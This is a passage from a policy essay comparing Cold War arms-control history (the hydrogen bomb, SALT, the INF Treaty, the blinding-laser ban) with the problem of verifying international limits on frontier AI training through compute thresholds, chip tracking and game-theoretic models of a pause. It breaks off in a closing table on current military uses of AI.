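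In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists the other members as Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment and John Dickey of Dartmouth College. The United States planned to test its hydrogen bomb design on 1 November 1952. The device was an experiment, too heavy at about 80 tons to be a usable weapon, but officials expected to be able to stockpile hydrogen bombs about 18 months after a successful test.

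The panel recommended postponing the test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. It gave several reasons:

- Once the United States had tested, the Soviet Union would feel obliged to follow, and an agreement would be much harder to reach.
- The test would come three days before a presidential election and would commit a president who had not yet taken office.
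- Soviet scientists might learn something from the fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts away from a nuclear explosion.
- Each country could check the agreement from outside the other's territory.

The last point was the most important, because the talks on atomic energy had broken down partly over inspection. American aircraft had detected the 1949 Soviet test by collecting fallout, and a hydrogen bomb would spread far more. As with MIRVs later, the panel's idea depended on the assumption that no government would rely on a weapon it had never tested.

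Senior officials rejected the idea in early October. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, told his colleagues to put it out of their minds and destroy any papers about it. Americans were fighting a war in Korea, few officials trusted Stalin to keep an agreement, and anyone who had opposed the hydrogen bomb was open to suspicion of disloyalty. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 partly because he had opposed it. Truman would have preferred to hold the test after the election but did not order a delay. The device exploded on schedule with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

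The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953. Its yield was about 400 kilotons, 1/26 that of the American device, and its design could not be made much more powerful. Soviet scientists tested a two-stage bomb of the American type in November 1955.

These dates suggest that the United States could have waited at little risk. Suppose it had postponed its test, the Soviet Union had gone ahead in August 1953, and the Americans had then needed six months to test their own device. With another 18 months to build weapons, they would have had hydrogen bombs by about August 1955, three months before the first Soviet test of the same type. In the meantime they would have had more than 800 ordinary atomic bombs, against perhaps 50 Soviet ones at the end of 1952.

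The American test may also have sped up the Soviet programme, because it showed that a much better design existed. Soviet scientists might have worked out part of that design from the fallout, although some later denied that they could analyse it well enough. If the denial is true, Stalin would have been less able than Truman to verify a ban, at least by analysing fallout.

The timing gives less reason to think the Soviets would have agreed. Their designers had been working on their first device since 1948, and in the autumn of 1952 they were less than a year from testing it. Stalin would have had to cancel it while the Americans kept a huge lead in ordinary atomic bombs. He might have been more willing to limit tests to about a megaton, because that would have allowed the 1953 device.

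McGeorge Bundy argues in The New York Review of Books that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". He had been the panel's secretary, so he was well informed but not impartial. He points out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, and he is right that Soviet acceptance therefore can't be ruled out. But the American government was unwilling as well, and Fermi and Rabi had raised the idea three years earlier without success.

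Even a successful ban might only have delayed the hydrogen bomb. *In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's history of these decisions, opens with the view that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, people could at most delay it.

### Offers that came too early

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences on each side. The Soviet Union, which then had about a quarter as many ICBMs as the United States, refused. Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which froze missile launchers.

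In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the difference mainly to inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors in 1964 but no longer did by 1972, because they could count Soviet silos from satellites. Even in 1964, neither side really wanted inspectors on its own territory. American officials worried that a visit might reveal details of their warheads and decoys, and eventually concluded that they could not accept inspections of their missile factories.

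But satellites are only part of the explanation. American satellites had photographed the Soviet Union since 1960, four years before the freeze proposal, though later ones were much better. (In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman date SALT I to 1979, which makes the interval look longer than it was.) The Soviet Union also moved its ICBMs into silos during the 1960s. In 1962 American analysts had struggled to tell its military missiles from its space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 they could tell them apart easily. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also overtaken the United States in ICBM numbers, so a freeze would no longer leave it permanently behind.

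All these changes made an agreement easier, so waiting helped. But in the meantime the Soviet Union had gone from about 200 ICBMs to about 1,600 launchers, and the United States had developed MIRVs. The freeze the two governments agreed on was at a far higher level and did not limit warheads.

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests for a different reason. American negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The number was not the only obstacle. Soviet officials regarded compulsory inspections as espionage, and the two sides had not agreed on what inspectors could do on site.

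In August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from a distance. They still allowed underground tests, and each country carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. With less fallout in the air, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban. Governments signed one in 1996, but it has never come into force.

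The treaty came fairly late, 18 years after the first atomic test and after both sides had tested hydrogen bombs. How well each side could observe the other determined the treaty's scope.

### How much an inspection may reveal

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival governments so rarely let each other's inspectors go anywhere at any time. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off. The familiar explanation for their failure is fear of cheating, but unrestricted inspections would make cheating impossible to hide.

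They argue that inspections also reveal other military information. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may discover how well the base is defended, which would help his government attack it. An agreement therefore has to require the inspected country to reveal enough to prove its compliance, but not so much that the other country would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

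A simplified version of their model shows how the first requirement works. Suppose that a country that cheats has a chance *s* of finishing a secret weapon in a given year. The weapon is worth *G* to it, compared with being caught, and a year's work costs *k*. Keeping the agreement is worth *V* more to the two countries together than letting it collapse, and *V* is the most that one can offer the other for complying. If *d* is the chance of catching a year's unsuccessful cheating, the country will comply when:

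*V* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*) ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

The left side is what the country can expect to lose, since the agreement ends if the weapon succeeds or if inspectors catch the attempt. The right side is what it can expect to gain. (This version ignores the lower value people put on future benefits.)

If *s* is 10 per cent, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *V* is 20, cheating has an expected gain of 8, and a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the country could work twice as fast, raising *s* to 20 per cent, deterrence would require a detection chance of about 88 per cent.

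Now suppose the country can safely admit inspectors who would catch cheating 60 per cent of the time, but more thorough inspections would expose its defences. An agreement can work in the slower case, because any inspections with a 33 to 60 per cent chance of catching cheating would satisfy both sides, but in the faster case no level of inspection would satisfy both.

If satellites and spies can already detect enough, the countries can do without inspectors and avoid the problem. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the great powers limited battleships in 1922 but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could easily see them, but factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain resisted inspections in the following years partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were.

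Their examples include Iraq, which had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States invaded in 2003. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. An inspector who learned enough about that office to prove that the weapons were gone would also have learned how Saddam's guards worked.

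The argument also fits the talks on atomic energy, where Stalin had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for American bombers. It fits MIRVs much less well. McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientists said American intelligence could monitor a test ban without inspectors, so on Coe and Vaynman's theory the two sides should have been able to agree. Coe and Vaynman might reply that the Joint Chiefs disagreed about monitoring, and that the theory depends on what officials believe. But the Joint Chiefs also wanted MIRVs to hit more targets, and better monitoring would not have changed that.

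Coe and Vaynman think a country that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. Smith's plan offered something like this: the Soviet Union would end its build-up, and the United States would give up MIRVs. Nixon turned it down.

### A limit after deployment

The clearest success after deployment was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, in 1976. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have such missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy weapons already in service, while the United States would only have had to cancel a planned deployment, and Soviet leaders refused. The United States began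 deploying its own missiles in Europe in late 1983, and a ban would now remove those missiles too, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept one.

Inspection was still an obstacle, because satellites could not reliably track missiles on trucks. At first the Americans demanded the right to inspect "anytime, anywhere". They lost their enthusiasm when they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, possibly including ones that had nothing to do with weapons.

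The solution was a narrower kind of inspection. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The missiles' first stages looked the same, but their second stages were different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage through the missile's container as it left the factory, without revealing much else. The Americans accepted the risk that the Soviets would hide a few violations.

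Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of foreign inspections. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned in 1986 that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without seriously weakening the country.

Gorbachev had come to power only in 1985, so the timing may have had more to do with politics than with the missiles. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change within a country can make agreements possible because it leaves rivals less certain what to expect. Countries that had assumed the other side would cheat may then take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive inspections. The INF Treaty fits this account at least as well as one based on how long the missiles had been deployed.

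### Bans before deployment

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had worked on such weapons, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, but no army had deployed them widely. The ban covers use and transfer to other countries, but not research or possession, and it does not provide for inspections.

The ban on blinding lasers is a success for early action, since armies have largely kept to it. But they gave up little, because they could keep lasers that measured distances, guided bombs or damaged enemy sensors. Lamberth and Scharre point out that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and permanent blindness seemed like needless suffering. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Generals wanted MIRVs and hydrogen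 bombs far more than blinding lasers.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a somewhat harder test, because orbiting bombs might have been useful. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide such weapons, so the treaty needed no inspections in space. Here too the two sides gave up less than it might seem, since ICBMs could deliver the same warheads more accurately. The Soviet Union soon deployed a missile that sent its warhead partway around the Earth, and the American government decided this did not break the treaty because the warhead never completed an orbit.

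### Weapons with civilian relatives

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, studied how a weapon's similarity to civilian technology affects the chances of limiting it. They separated two properties that people often lump together as "dual use". The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

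| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | ICBMs since 1970, early satellites: the best prospects | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear and chemical technology: narrow agreements, often with thorough inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

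Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. They found only one agreement in the category least suited to arms control, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective means of verification.

A technology can become easier or harder to limit over time. Rockets became easier to limit when the Soviet Union put its ICBMs in silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Satellites became harder to limit because, by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. An earlier ban would have been easier to check, even if nobody had yet tested an anti-satellite weapon.

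The framework explains less about MIRVs, because the difficulty there was to tell one weapon from another, not a weapon from a civilian rocket.

### What time changes

Coe and Vaynman's model helps show why deployment can make a weapon easier to limit in some ways and harder in others. After testing and deployment, a country can usually build more of the weapon faster, which raises *s*, so other countries need better detection. The country has also already spent much of the money that an agreement would have saved, which lowers *V* and again calls for better detection.

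A single violation usually matters less after deployment. Building a hundred weapons in secret gives a country an enormous advantage if nobody else has any, but changes little if both sides already have thousands. Coe and Vaynman make this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A ban before deployment is always a limit of zero, so monitoring has to detect violations that would be tolerable under a later ceiling.

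On balance, deployment can raise or lower the detection chance needed. In the earlier example, 33 per cent was enough. Suppose that after deployment the country can cheat twice as fast and the agreement is worth half as much, so *s* is 20 per cent and *V* is 10. If a successful violation is now worth 50, the other side needs a detection chance of 75 per cent. If it is worth only 30, 25 per cent is enough, which is less than before deployment.

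The difficulty of detection also changes as a weapon moves from testing to deployment. MIRVs became harder to detect once testing ended, but ICBM launchers became easier to count, because silos were easier to find than missiles scattered among factories and test ranges. Better sensors help at any stage, but only if the weapon has features they can detect.

A country's position relative to its rival matters just as much, and the model barely covers it. The country that is behind becomes more willing to accept a freeze as it catches up. If the leader is still testing, the best time for a freeze may be brief, after the other country has nearly caught up but before the tests are complete. For MIRVs, that time was probably around 1969. For the hydrogen bomb, there may never have been such a time, because the Soviet Union was far behind in ordinary atomic bombs throughout the period when a test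 ban would have stopped both countries' programmes.

### What so few cases can prove

The INF Treaty shows that governments can ban a class of missile after deploying it, and the ban on blinding lasers shows that they can act before wide deployment. A handful of cases like these is enough to disprove a general rule about timing, but not to establish how often either happens.

These cases are also a biased sample. Early bans are easiest for weapons that few governments want, which makes early action look more effective than it would be for an important weapon. Late limits also look more effective than they are, because a weapon that proved useless may disappear without a treaty, and nobody counts that as a failure to act early. Writers on missed opportunities pick cases such as MIRVs because the results were bad, so they may overlook early offers whose rejection did little harm.

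The cases are also not independent. Most involve the same two countries in the same forty years, and sometimes the same people. Acheson oversaw the atomic energy plan of 1946 and appointed the hydrogen bomb panel of 1952. Paul Nitze, who later opposed Smith's approach to SALT, attended one of that panel's first meetings. If something peculiar to the American–Soviet rivalry explains the results, studying more Cold War treaties will not reveal it.

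The two academic studies reduce these problems but do not remove them. Coe and Vaynman write that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important, but they come from only three settings. Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every modern weapon technology, which better guards against picking convenient examples. However, their most favourable category contains only two of the 29 periods and their least favourable only five. They also had to judge when a technology such as satellites moved from one category to another, and they already knew the outcome.

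Documents showing what officials thought at the time can support a narrower claim better than a count of treaties can. For example, the American intelligence estimate of July 1968 is good evidence that MIRV testing created a deadline for verification, even if many other weapons followed a different pattern.

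## Does time make limits on AI harder to verify and enforce?

A ban on MIRVs had a deadline because other countries could watch the flight tests but could not see what a deployed missile carried. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, poses a similar problem. Developers create these systems, called models, in training runs, where thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers called weights until the model performs well. The chips, data centres and electricity needed for this are called compute. A large training run is hard to hide, but the finished model is a computer file, which is easier to conceal.

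### A training run and a finished model

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Developers routinely make many copies of a model's weights during training, because they hold the weights on many chips at once and save them at intervals. If a government promised to delete a dangerous model, other governments would have no reliable way to confirm that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement should prevent anyone from training such models. Otherwise, inspectors would have to watch every cluster large enough to run one.

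Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also regards a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event that can produce evidence before the model is complete. He writes that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after the developer has copied the model have provided information but no warning.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that analysts can usually identify a data centre from satellite pictures if it has the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. This estimate comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller sites. Since 10,000 chips is the bottom of Barnett's range, other countries can probably find most of the places where frontier training happens today.

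### Where the comparison fails

Satellites and radar might have been enough to verify a ban on MIRV tests, because radar could show a missile releasing separately aimed warheads, which had no peaceful use. They would not be enough to verify a limit on AI training. A satellite can show a data centre, but the chips inside may be training a model, answering customers' questions or doing permitted research. To learn which, other countries would need records or equipment from inside, much as an inspector at a plutonium plant would have in 1946. Satellites and radar would help even less with other things governments may want to check, such as which safety tests a developer carried out. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes such tests among the possible subjects of verification.

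MIRVs were also easier to undo than AI models, because inspectors could eventually count the warheads on a missile, whereas nobody can count the copies of a file. Even after a country had finished testing MIRVs, it still had to build every warhead, while copying a model costs almost nothing.

AI is easier to observe in one respect, because a finished model needs chips to run on, and a country that wanted millions of copies working at once would again need large data centres. How reassuring this is depends on the danger. A few chips may be enough for a model to help a small group make a biological weapon, but if a country tried to replace its entire research workforce with AI, other countries should be able to see the data centres.

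Lastly, testing a MIRV still required a long-range missile flight no matter how much engineers learned, but the compute needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year.

### Why a compute threshold weakens

Many proposals for an international agreement would ban or license training runs above a certain amount of compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with outright bans, which start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Governments care about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the proposals use compute as a substitute. Compute becomes a worse substitute as algorithmic progress lets developers train equally capable models with less of it.

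Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today, and governments ban runs above 10²⁶ to leave a tenfold margin. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. If the original run used 100,000 chips, a run of the same length would need:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 |
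| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 410 |

After 25 months, a developer could train the dangerous model without breaking the rule. At about the same time, the training run would fit on 10,000 chips, below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. To keep their margin, governments would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year and find ever smaller sites. The table assumes that chips stay the same, and better chips would further reduce the number needed.

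A threshold on training compute also misses some of what makes a model capable. Developers can get better answers from an existing model by letting it work longer on each question. They can also train it further, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and it does not do much to slow that improvement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past improvements researchers could have developed under various caps on compute, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects AI to keep improving under a cap, through better algorithms and data. Barnett accepts that a limit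 meant to last more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. Research restrictions would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because governments would have to track what people were working on.

### How fast algorithms improve

A threefold yearly gain is towards the low end of current estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of about twofold to sixfold, and Barnett's range is threefold to sixtyfold. A tenfold margin lasts 40 months at a twofold yearly gain, 15 months at sixfold, and less than seven months at sixtyfold.

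Estimates from direct comparisons of individual models vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports yearly reductions in compute of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method quite unreliable because so few models are suitable for comparison.

The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Researchers adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, small runs have improved by less than the headline figures, and a low threshold would weaken more slowly than in the table. But the result rests partly on extrapolation, and future improvements may not follow the same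 pattern.

### Tracking chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure declared chips follow the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the third task to fail first as thresholds drop.

New chips are the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chip factories will probably spread more slowly than uranium mines did after 1946, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

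The best-known estimate for chips already in use comes from Plan A, a proposal for an American–Chinese agreement that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published in July 2026. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000. That is more than Barnett thinks a frontier training run requires, though chips scattered among many owners are much less useful than chips in one building.

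Whether 300,000 missing chips would matter depends on what governments fear. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report the claim that a covert project could not keep pace with the declared ones. That would reassure a government worried about falling behind, but not one that thinks certain models are dangerous whoever is ahead, because algorithmic progress would eventually make the missing chips sufficient to build those models.

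Governments would miss less of the world's compute by starting to track chips early. If the total doubles every six months, the chips that exist today will provide only one-sixteenth of it in two years. A government that began tracking new chips now would have a record of nearly all the rest by then.

Very low thresholds would be a problem even with good records. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that it may be difficult to exempt data centres with only hundreds or low thousands of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. A rule strict enough to cover a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to cover consumer gaming hardware too. In the example above, governments would reach that point in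 about seven years.

### Why a pause could become harder to keep

A pause could become fragile even if inspectors knew where every chip was. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. The leader stays ahead by the same amount, but the longer the pause lasts, the more compute a country could use if it decided to cheat, and the less time it would need to overtake the other.

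Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked what an agreement like Plan A would need. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the purpose is to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the world is ready for it.

In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first about 81 per cent of its progress comes from what the leader has already worked out. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and depends on its own, slower research.

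Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. The follower catches up in 8.61 months if it starts cheating 12 months into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it starts after 24.

In the model, a country can respond to a breach only until the cheater overtakes it. Gan's main example assumes that a country can restart its programme immediately, so the leader has as long to respond as the follower needs to catch up.

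### How much monitoring the countries need

Gan assigns each country a value for each outcome:

- 2.5 if both keep the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

These come from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, and the two countries share it equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

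Let *m* be the strength of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a country's cheating. Let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that a cheater gets through the whole window unnoticed is e^(−*mw*). If inspectors do notice, the other country restarts and both end up racing, which is worth 1.0. A country therefore keeps the agreement if:

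2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

This simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

The countries also have to be willing to pay for it. Gan sets the cost to each at 27 × *m*. Since keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. That is one every 18 months. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring it needs does not exceed this amount:

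0.383/*w* ≤ 0.0556, so *w* ≥ 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Within the 0.0556 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, cooperation is "supportable", meaning each country does best by complying if it expects the other to comply. But each also does best by racing if it expects the other to race, so the model does not predict that the countries will agree.

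If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to overtake the leader. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of almost 14 months, which they do not have even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

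### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic mechanism is sound. If compute keeps growing while AI capabilities stay frozen, a cheater will need less and less time to catch up. The dates are much less certain, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. He acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the same formulas give a required window of about 8.6 months, and cooperation becomes unsustainable around month 12. If control is worth 2, a country gains nothing by cheating and no monitoring is needed.

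The model's standard for deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a country from cheating, but a country that cheats anyway will succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to cut that success rate to 10 per cent would need 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the rate either side will accept.

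In the main example, only the leader's time to respond to cheating shrinks. The follower's stays at 12 months, even though the leader's compute is also growing. When Gan lets both times shrink and assumes that 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation can be sustained only until month 12.4.

Being overtaken may also matter less than is assumed in the model. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the point where the leader stopped, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

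Gan takes the growth of compute as given. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation could be sustained only until month 10.9. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts slower growth, because larger projects take longer and investors will want to see returns first. Governments could also agree to stop building data centres. In Gan's model, this would stop the response window from shrinking, though a country would have to give up the commercial use of the extra compute. But Gan assumes that a pause stops all work on capabilities. If researchers elsewhere kept publishing better algorithms, a cheater could use them and the window would shrink faster.

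Parity may make a freeze fairer but leave both sides less time to react to cheating, which complicates the lesson from SALT. Soviet leaders became more willing to accept a freeze as they approached parity. In Gan's model, however, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the standard monitoring cost. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

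Waiting can help in some versions of the model. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, Gan's model gives a race at the start of the pause an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower advance than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After about six months of safety research, a race is less dangerous and the threat becomes credible, so cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

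This is a working paper by a single author, who used an AI system to help derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. Readers can check the 6.89-month figure by hand, but the catch-up times depend on the simulations. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and he counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the military and commercial secrets it might reveal.

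That last omission could decide whether there is an agreement at all. The model assumes that monitoring costs 27 per unit, and no agreement can start if the cost exceeds 47. Revealing secrets would therefore prevent an agreement if it did three-quarters as much harm as the inspections cost in resources. The resource cost itself may be small. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of single-digit billions of dollars for the first verification equipment, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

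### How better monitoring can narrow agreement

Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws three warnings from the history of arms control. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them.

He warns that evidence of compliance often reveals secrets too, which is also Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why arms control is rare. To check a training run, monitors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information could show a rival how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, which sites do military work and how a company organises its most valuable process.

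He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. The records that software uses to recognise a forbidden run may also reveal, for example, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Rivals can keep the records and analyse them years later with more capable AI, so a country deciding what to disclose has to guess what future systems will be able to infer.

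He also warns that no instrument can settle how much verification is enough. The numbers of inspections that Washington and Moscow proposed for a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Governments limiting AI would have to make similar judgements about how large an undeclared training run they could tolerate missing. Opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable violation as proof that verification was impossible.

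Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A country that limits the data it shares to protect its secrets leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Critics in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which cooperation can be supported by almost 13 months. If Daley is right, part of that gain could disappear, because cheaper and more powerful monitoring may also expose more secrets.

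Daley offers no measurements, so his argument shows that there is a risk but not how large it is. The X-ray scanner that inspectors used under the INF Treaty is a partial counterexample, because it revealed little beyond whether a missile was banned. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way, showing whether a country is complying and letting that country see exactly what other information leaves the site. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a determined government.

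Daley also suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate limits. An international group of scientists tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions in this way and developed much of the verification system for the 1996 test ban treaty, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

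## Should governments seek limits on advanced AI now or wait?

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots and other AI products, so governments can no longer limit AI as a whole before deployment. The history of MIRVs and the hydrogen bomb is mainly relevant to narrower uses that armed forces and companies have only begun to adopt, such as AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, weapons that choose their own targets, and AI that does AI research without people.

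### What is already in use

No government has said that it lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI is more likely to help officers interpret warnings and to recommend responses. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI could make leaders believe they have found a brief advantage. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly decided that a satellite warning of a missile attack was false. An officer might find it harder to reject the advice of an AI system that had been right for years.

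Autonomous weapons are further along. Once a person has switched one on, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Diplomats worry about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). But published information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

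AI companies use their own models for a growing share of their research, though people still supervise it. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, which are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

| | Late 2026 | What another country can see from outside |
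|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | People decide; software may advise them | Almost nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | Testing and some use | The weapon, but usually not whether a person chose the target |
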